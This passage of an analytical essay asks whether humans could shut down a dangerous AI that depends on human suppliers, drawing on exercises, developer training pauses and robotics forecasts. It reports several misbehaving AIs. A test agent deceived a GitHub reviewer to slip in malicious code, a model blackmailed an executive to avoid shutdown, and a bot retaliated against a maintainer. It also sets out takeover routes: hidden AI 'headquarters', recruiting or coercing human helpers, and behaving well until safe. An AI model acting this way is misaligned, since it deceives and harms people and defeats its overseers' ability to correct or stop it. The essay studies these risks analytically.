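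Smith and colleagues revealed that AI agents were behind the cyberattack only in the second of two rounds, which was set a week after the first. Players in the first round therefore had to decide whom to blame, as well as how to respond and prevent another attack.

The players wanted to do very different things depending on the culprit:

- If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
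- If terrorists had attacked, they would build a broad international coalition and would like China to join it.
- If a rogue AI had attacked, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

The players did not think the United States could mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. If they wrongly blamed China for something an AI had done, they would therefore waste time and alienate a government whose help they needed to stop the AI.

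Players thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attacks. They wanted to isolate suspect data centres, strengthen the defences of vital infrastructure, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to take disruptive action, but they also worried about its effect on the economy and asked for estimates that nobody could give them.

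In two of the groups, players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the country's recovery. At least some players in every group wanted AI-based defences against future attacks, and that kind of reliance makes a general shutdown harder.

The exercises made attribution easier than it might be in reality, because players eventually received a definite answer. In September 2026, the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It noted that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents in the same period but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but identifying their developer still took four days and a lucky exchange about credentials.

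*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 players acted as cabinet ministers while criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. These players knew which model was involved, but they had not agreed beforehand how bad things had to get before they declared a crisis, so they spent time arguing about that instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was.

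The players' government had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against FlowGPT would mean admitting a mistake and damaging the company. Then a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The players lost their leverage over the first developer, because restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep its abilities away from criminals. In the threshold rule, political embarrassment had raised C and the published weights had lowered s.

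### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

For the argument from dependence, the best evidence that people will accept losses to stop an AI is how the companies have behaved since July. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. It later said its extra security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

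In August OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI then announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company resumed smaller runs first and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

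Anthropic initially suggested that it didn't need a similar pause, claiming that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Axios reported that Anthropic had also paused some of its work after its own incidents and had already resumed most of it.

On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the kill switch failed, although OpenAI says it contained the incident. OpenAI stopped again, this time pausing training of its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It also halted the release of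 a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

In the most significant pause since October, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

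Outsiders have no good way to check this delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. It still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and released new versions of two of them on 9 November.

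Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It does at least suggest that losing six weeks of training is not ruinous.

These decisions make it hard to claim that competing companies will never stop. But the companies mostly stopped training and testing, and customers could keep using existing models. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks relied on would be much harder. Anthropic did disable models for all its customers earlier in 2026, but only because the American government had ordered it to restrict access.

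### Stopping before a rival does

A developer deciding alone will probably count only its own losses, though most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion but the developer only $10 billion, and that stopping the AI would cost $1 billion and have a 90% chance of preventing the disaster. Stopping would be worthwhile for the world if the chance of disaster were above about 0.11%, but for the developer only if it were above about 11%.

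Competition raises the developer's threshold further. If a rival's model would cause the same disaster half the time anyway, stopping alone has only a 0.45 chance of preventing it, and the threshold doubles to 22%. If both developers stopped together, the chance of preventing it would return to 0.9. So each might reasonably refuse to stop first but still welcome a rule that made both stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that control over AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

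His company's rules show the effect of competition. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and wants the law to impose a waiting period on every leading developer. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the race with other companies.

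OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work without waiting for each other, so rivalry has not prevented all pauses. But the longest pause whose length was stated lasted six weeks, which is shorter than the lead Amodei describes. The companies have not yet had to choose between stopping and falling far behind.

Governments face the same problem. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

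In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so China would probably have to slow down too. In his view, stopping first would show China that the United States was serious and gain time to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would want American developers to resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

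## Whether an AI could keep people working for it

Even if the American and Chinese governments both decided to stop an AI, they would need many other people to carry out the decision. These people work for different employers in different countries, and some might gain by keeping the AI running. They are not the single supplier that the argument from dependence assumes. Premise 4 is that the AI could not make them keep it running.

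Like Butler's engine driver, most suppliers will keep an AI running because it is their job. While business goes on as usual, an AI might have to influence only the few people who could raise the alarm or order a shutdown. If a government ordered a general cut-off and most people supported it, the AI would need people willing to defy the order at every essential stage of production.

### A population that acts only through the internet

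Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems could overpower humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He sets aside why they might want to and assumes for the sake of argument that they would work together against us.

Suppose that around 2036 a developer builds an AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely on a computer. Karnofsky estimates that the hardware used to train this AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, because training takes far more computation than running. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware.

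He compares AI systems without bodies to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should also worry about the AI systems.

The size of this population depends on the training run being very large. Training the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model described earlier takes as much computation as running it on 300 trillion tokens. A copy that read or wrote ten tokens a second without a break would process about 315 million tokens a year, so the same computation could run roughly a million copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure is hundreds of times larger, but a million is still more workers than almost any company employs.

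The comparison with another planet also leaves out the AIs' dependence on humans. People on another planet would grow their own food, so nobody on Earth could starve them. Karnofsky accepts that humans could unplug the servers and that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he answers that they would look for an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers without anyone shutting them down. They might recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once AIs were in charge. The allies would rent the servers in their own names, so the operation would look like an ordinary business to the authorities. Until they had somewhere safe, the AIs would mostly behave well, as rebels do when an early revolt would fail.

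A headquarters of this kind would help an AI hide among its suppliers' other customers, but the AI would still need electricity and spare parts from those suppliers. The headquarters would also have to be fairly small, since the hardware for hundreds of millions of copies would be hard to hide.

### Stalin's allies

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares a power-seeking AI with Joseph Stalin, who became dictator of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence. Byrnes points out that Stalin's colleagues could have said they would jail him if they caught him trying to gain power, just as some people say they would shut down an AI. The colleagues never jailed Stalin, and Byrnes asks why an AI would be different.

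Lenin had even warned Stalin's colleagues about him. In notes dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin advised the Communist Party to remove Stalin as general secretary. Party leaders heard the notes in May 1924 but kept Stalin in the post. Two of the most powerful, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, were more worried about Leon Trotsky, much as the Tlaxcalans were more worried about the Aztecs than about Cortés. Stalin later turned on both and had them shot in 1936.

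One reply to Byrnes is that Stalin spent years building and breaking alliances, and started from a post that already gave him a lot of power. He also took over a state that other people had built and were still running. The person who replied expects that a successful AI takeover would probably happen the same way. An AI could get a similar post if a large organisation let it choose staff, set budgets and decide who had access to what.

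Stalin's rise is good evidence that people may fail to remove someone they know is dangerous while they still can. It is weaker evidence that an AI could rise the same way, because Stalin's followers could expect careers under him and had no reason to think he would replace them all with machines.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about when self-sufficient AI might arrive, but both think the number of people an AI needs would matter long before it fell to zero. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems now takes tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to measure the number properly and track it over time. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

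Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, doubts that a small workforce would be enough. Machines might do 99% of a job, but somebody would still have to be there to do the rest. If a vital material came from a mine in Chile, the AI would need a person at that mine. It would also need people to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee isn't sure whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

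Finding one willing helper can be much easier than getting every member of a group to cooperate. Suppose an AI needs one helper, and each person it asks has a 5% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. If it asks 100 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Now suppose it needs 100 particular specialists, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

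This supports AI Impacts' view that an AI would find it hard to win over everyone with the skills it needed. An AI can choose the greediest or most gullible person to rent it a server, but it has far less choice among engineers who know how to run a particular fab. But the calculation assumes that each specialist decides independently and that nobody can replace those who refuse. If most specialists stayed at work, the others might feel they had to as well.

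Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Software already tells many warehouse workers which shelf to go to next through a headset. They accept this as part of a job with a human employer, so it doesn't prove Lee wrong, but people evidently don't refuse work just because a machine gives the instructions.

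### Paying

An AI with money could buy most of what it needed. If it rented servers from a cloud company, the company would pay for the electricity and repairs, and the people doing the work wouldn't need to know who the customer was. An AI can't legally own property or sign a contract, so it would need someone to do this for it, but one person might be enough. Holden Karnofsky speculates in Cold Takes that AIs could reward such people with valuable inventions or advice on making money, but he gives no example of this happening.

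North Korea has paid people to do something similar. Its IT workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, which posted laptops to what they thought were the workers' homes. An Arizona woman kept dozens of these laptops running in her house so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme involved more than 300 companies and lasted about three years, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for her part in it. A foreign government was therefore able to keep hardware running inside a hostile country by paying someone there, although a houseful of laptops is much easier to hide than a data centre.

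Governments could make it harder for an AI to pay human helpers by freezing suspicious accounts and requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. A helper might also keep the money and not do the work, since an AI couldn't take anyone to court. Payment would work much less well after a general cut-off, because few people would take a bribe to serve something they expected to kill them, and the AI would have to find willing helpers in every essential trade.

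### Persuading

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of whom work at Oxford University or the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans with strong reasons to try. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

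| Who did the persuading | Number of persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They lost to the AI, and lost again after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

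The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

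In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 professional fundraisers tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and the fundraisers by about 7p.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the fundraising conversations no longer had a detectable effect on a new donation.

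Persuading someone to give up a few pence is very different from persuading an engineer to defy the government and lose her friends. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and the AI's human rivals were strangers to them. An engineer deciding whether to keep a power plant running would hear from colleagues and family too. But an AI that people worked with every day could talk to them repeatedly, and the experiments didn't test the effect of that.

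A short-lived effect could still help an AI prevent a cut-off. If a shutdown needed the approval of all five officials on a committee, the AI might only have to make one of them hesitate for a week. To keep millions of people working after a general cut-off, it would have to change their minds much more deeply and for much longer.

People could protect the officials by keeping them out of contact with the AI they were judging, or by limiting how much it could send them. They could also consult other AI systems, but this would help only if those systems were trustworthy.

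### Deceiving

Deception might require the AI to influence the fewest people. If a company's managers thought an AI was working normally, everyone who supplied it would keep doing so for the usual reasons. Cold Takes describes AIs that appear to make money for a company while secretly using its servers for their own plans. They would have to fool only the monitoring systems and the people who checked on them, perhaps a few dozen people at a large developer.

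In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive people outside the organisation testing it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which seven models had to solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs using Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

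In the most serious run, the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It had found a web domain in its test environment that also appeared in the email address of the project's developer. It submitted a change containing malicious code to the project, and needed the developer to approve it.

A student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the malicious code and warned the developer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how the agent then altered the code to look harmless, argued with Demir, and used a second fake account to claim that it had independently reviewed the change. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt himself. He ran the code on an isolated system, examined it with help from Anthropic's Claude, and confirmed that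 it was malicious. The developer refused the change.

The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but called the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases because it depended on people being alert.

The agent may not have fully understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulations and found that the model often gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic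 replayed the original run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

The incident shows that an AI may deceive strangers without instructions when it needs something from them. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could keep suppliers working for months. The agent needed one approval and failed to get it because one outsider looked carefully and had a safe way to test his suspicion. A longer deception would give more people a chance to do the same. But this agent was pushing people to approve something new. An AI that needed its suppliers to carry on as usual would give them less reason to look carefully.

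Agents might also help one another. One agent in the tests left public messages inviting others working on the same challenge to cooperate, and AISI found that later agents used accounts it had left behind. Several agents could make a lie more convincing by appearing to confirm it independently, as the two fake accounts did when they pressured Demir.

### Coercing

A threat might work on someone the AI couldn't bribe, persuade or fool. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported experiments in which AI models managed a fictional company's email. In one, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, and because the executive was fictional, the experiment didn't test whether a real person would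 give in.

A bot has put milder pressure on a real person. *A Bot Published a Hit Piece on the Developer* describes how Scott Shambaugh, who reviews code for the popular chart-drawing program matplotlib, rejected a bot's contribution. The bot then published an article attacking him. This was retaliation, not a threat made in advance, but other reviewers might think of it before rejecting a bot's code.

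If an AI threatened an executive who could cancel a shutdown, only that person would need to give in. Threatening a whole workforce in secret would be much harder. If each person had a 10% chance of reporting the threat, the chance that nobody did would be 35% with ten people but only 0.5% with 50. Once the threats became public, people who had disagreed about the danger might start working together against it.

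An AI that no longer needed secrecy could coerce more people. As Hume observed, a ruler with loyal guards can force many others to obey, and an AI could do much of the surveillance itself. But it would still struggle to control experts whose work it didn't fully understand. An engineer with tacit knowledge of a chip factory could ruin a batch and blame a faulty machine.

Dependence also limits what an AI can credibly threaten. If it threatened to destroy the electricity grid that powered it, people might reasonably doubt that it would follow through. A threat against a distant city wouldn't have this problem. Cold Takes argues that AIs with enough weapons could make governments reluctant to attack their headquarters, just as governments are reluctant to attack many small countries. But a small country can usually feed itself for a while, whereas the AIs would still need chips, and governments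 that didn't dare to attack might still refuse to sell them any.

### Why people are hard to manage

Adam Elkus argued in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that stories about AI takeover make people far too easy to control. In these stories, only the humans face the difficulties that the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, such as bad information, broken equipment and other people's mistakes, even though the AI needs people to do everything for it.

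Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely in secret and depended on spies and officials to tell him how Ukrainians would respond, but they told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus thinks an AI would have the same trouble because the people it relied on would have their own interests, and an AI that tried to cheat people might be cheated itself. He points out that Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the software that manages them into raising fares.

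Elkus accepts that this argument doesn't rule out an AI takeover. It does make elaborate plots less believable, particularly those in which thousands of people have to do unfamiliar things at the right moment. The argument applies less to an AI that depends on people doing their everyday jobs. An AI that deals with suppliers directly might also be better informed than Putin was, since it could compare what thousands of them told its copies.

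Friction would also affect the people trying to stop an AI. Elkus mentions how badly American health authorities failed to get the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. A general cut-off would require people to give up far more than wearing a mask did, and to agree about a danger that many of them couldn't see. If they argued for long enough, the AI could keep its suppliers without organising anyone.

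## Whether an AI could do without people

An AI that could run its own power plants and make its own chips would not have to persuade, pay or frighten people to keep it running. Premise 5 of the argument from dependence is that no AI could replace its human suppliers before they stopped it. The premise is clearly true today. People disagree about whether it will stay true for ten years or fifty, and much of the disagreement is about robots.

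### What a self-sufficient AI would have to do

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived. If every human suddenly died, a self-sufficient population of AIs would carry on with the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place.

A population of AI copies without people would have to repair and replace everything that wore out, or it would lose power. It would also have to grow. For a while, more efficient software could fit more copies onto the same hardware. Eventually the population would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, print chips on them, and build more data centres and power plants. Over longer periods it would need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection from rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

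An AI would need equipment as well as knowledge to do all this. If people still staffed every power plant when they died, an AI that knew how to run the plants might not be able to build robots fast enough to keep the grid running. Cotra expects the time between AI having the knowledge and having the equipment to be short, because AI companies, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers would race to automate once AI could do the work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

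Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. A few people would still be doing odd jobs around the fabs and power plants, and it would be unclear how hard they would be to replace. Anyone relying on premise 5 might therefore not notice when it stopped being true.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, also describes three stages in which machines could take over a field of work. She defines each by what would happen to output if all the people stopped working.

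| Stage | Effect of removing the people |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, perhaps catastrophically, but not to zero |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AIs stopped instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises |

Farming has not reached adequacy. Harvests would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but the machines would produce nothing if nobody did any farm work. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person who tries to help a chess program only makes it play worse.

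Cotra applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of mines, fabs, power plants and data centres. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may already have reached it. She expects parity about two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require making enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

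AIs could reach supremacy in research without weakening premise 5, because they would still shut down if nobody maintained the power plants. Premise 5 starts to fail around adequacy in production, even though AIs might still be far worse than people at running a chip factory at that point.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the stock of AI chips has been doubling every year and each chip lasts six years. One year's output is then about half the stock. If everyone died and the AIs could sustain only 5% of that output, they would add chips equal to about 2.5% of the original stock each year. As the old chips wore out, the stock would shrink and level off at about 2.5% × 6, or 15%, of its original size. AIs that were terrible at making chips could therefore survive in reduced numbers, as long as they could also maintain the electricity supply and the rest of the supply chain. They would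 not meet Cotra's definition until their numbers could grow again.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and more likely than not will arrive within ten. In their debate, Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's 50% chance within ten years would mean nearly 7% a year, and Lee's 10% chance within 20 years about 0.5%. Their estimates for the near future therefore differ by a factor of more than ten. But Lee's median implies that premise 5 will probably fail within the lifetime of many people now alive. He also accepts Cotra's guess that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, so neither thinks the change is almost complete.

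Lee bases his caution on years of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour, take lunch to people at George Mason University. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they looked ready to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs and thin profits held them back. He also points to Waymo, whose driverless cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

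These delays are good evidence that a convincing demonstration can come many years before widespread use. They may be weaker evidence about fabs, because AI companies badly want more output and would pay far more for a working robot than students pay for lunch delivery.

### Robot hands

Lee doubts that current robots can match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it, a harder task for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited from memory an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't yet have touch sensors good enough to collect the data from which a robot could learn human dexterity. She also gave a common reply, that robots could combine other sensors, as driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lasers.

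Cotra thinks robots' "brains" are probably a bigger obstacle than their bodies. Remote control is one way to test this, because a person supplies the intelligence. Steven Byrnes points out that students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person operates them. This suggests the bodies are already fairly good for housework, but cooking leaves much more room for error than replacing a part inside a chip-making machine.

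Robots may not need better hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### Reliability and the number of robots

Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He expects that once a robot has all the relevant human abilities, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

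A simple calculation shows how much durability matters. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year. After n more years, they will have made this many in total:

10,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

The total passes 10 million after nine more years. If each robot lasts one year, the working stock is the latest year's output, 10,000 × 2ⁿ, which passes 10 million after ten years. If robots last less than a year, the working stock is roughly the year's output multiplied by the fraction of a year each one lasts.

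| How long each robot lasts | Years to 10 million if output doubles every year | Years to 10 million if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 9 | 17 |
| One year | 10 | 20 |
| One month | 14 | 28 |
| One week | 16 | 32 |

The figure of 10 million robots is an assumption, but not an absurd one. A robot that worked day and night at human speed would do as much work as about four people with 40-hour weeks, so 10 million robots could do the work of about 40 million people.

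Slower growth delays the AI more than fragile robots do. The wait grows by six years if robots last a week instead of a year, and by ten if output doubles every two years instead of every year. But this comparison understates the problem with fragile robots. To keep 10 million robots working when each lasts only a week, factories would have to build 520 million a year, five or six times the number of cars and trucks the world makes. Repairs would help a great deal. In Lee's example, a robot fails after a week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Another robot could replace the motor if it was dexterous enough.

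### How fast robot production is growing

Production of humanoid robots has already passed the example's starting point. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. TechNode (2026) gives a lower half-year figure of about 19,100. By the end of September, Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000, the number that another research firm, Omdia (2024), had forecast for all of 2030.

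Starting the calculation at 50,000 instead of 10,000 shortens the timeline by about two years. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that shipments will exceed 510,000 in 2030, growing by nearly 95% a year. If that growth continued, output would pass 10 million a year in 2035, just before Cotra's ten years end. New industries rarely keep growing that fast for a decade, but the Omdia forecast shows that people can also underestimate them.

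Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. By that test, the evidence from 2026 favours Cotra. But most of these robots do little that would help an AI survive. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, and only 13% into manufacturing. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that robots serving the public in places such as theme parks and shops accounted for most of the recent growth. Factory and warehouse robots were still at the trial stage.

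Conventional industrial robots are far more common than humanoids. Toyota thinks it may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, mostly ordinary factory machines, while companies worldwide bought only about 7,000 humanoids for industry and professional services in 2025, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). A fixed robot arm can weld car bodies for years, but it can't walk over to another machine and repair it. Shipment counts also leave out how long each robot lasts and how often it breaks down, which Lee considers just as important as the number shipped.

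### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

Small errors matter because an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps to make. If each step independently succeeded 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips would work. At 99% per step, only about one chip in 23,000 would. An AI could look for the right settings by running many experiments at once, but a wafer commonly takes around three months to get through a fab. Each round of experiments that depended on finished chips from the previous round would therefore add around three months.

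Cotra has two replies. Companies will train AI on what the workers know, because automating their jobs would be profitable. AI might also become good enough at learning that it could teach itself the work, by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error. Training from the workers seems more dependable while they are alive, since they can correct mistakes. An AI that had to start after they were gone would rely much more on teaching itself.

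Some companies are already trying to teach workers' skills to robots. In tests at Toyota, workers wear devices modelled on the fingers of a wheeled robot called ELEY and repeat a task until the robot can do it alone. Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak* reports that after 1,500 repetitions in two weeks, ELEY could fold a T-shirt almost without error. Diagnosing a fault in a chip-making machine is far harder than folding a T-shirt, and much of the skill lies in knowing what to look for.

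Fabs are already highly automated, but they still need people. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* reports that workers move materials between floors and unpack products, and in older fabs they push containers of wafers on carts. The three companies are working on a shared charging standard so they can use mobile robots for more of this work.

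Maintenance will be harder to automate. On 1 September 2026 Samsung set up a team to put robots into its chip plants, probably starting with the equipment maintenance that contractors and engineers now do. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*, the work is at an early stage because parts and procedures differ between machines. Samsung must standardise the procedures before robots can follow them, which means writing down some of what its engineers know. Tacit knowledge should therefore shrink as automation proceeds.

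Samsung wants AI to run its factories by 2030. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) notes that there are no published figures on how well the robots perform or how often people have to step in. Those figures would be more useful than Samsung's target date for judging premise 5, because a factory still depends on people if its robots need human help even once a day.

### The last 1% of each job

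Lee expects people to keep doing the last few percent of many jobs, because a robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can bring it parts. Robotics could therefore improve rapidly while people remained essential. He watches humanoids in particular because they might eventually do the remaining tasks too. Cotra would also count specialised machines that took over more of the chain, but she accepts that the last part might need humanoids or something more exotic.

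The number of people an AI depends on may fall more slowly than their share of the work. If AI production needs 30 million people now, it would still need 3 million after robots took over 99% of the work and production grew tenfold. Growth could hide the loss of human leverage, because the industry would still employ millions of people even though it needed far fewer for each chip.

But companies often leave the last 1% of tasks to people only because people are cheaper. Lee is thinking mainly about when robots could replace people at a reasonable cost, while self-sufficiency requires only that robots could replace them at any cost. A factory manager wouldn't buy a $500,000 robot to carry one box an hour, but an AI with no people left to hire might build one. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two forecasts. It supports Cotra's forecast only if an expensive robot could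 do the leftover tasks, and Lee doubts that today's robots could do many of them at any price.

### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient without large numbers of robots. Very capable systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living things already build and repair themselves from common materials, so this doesn't seem to violate any physical law.

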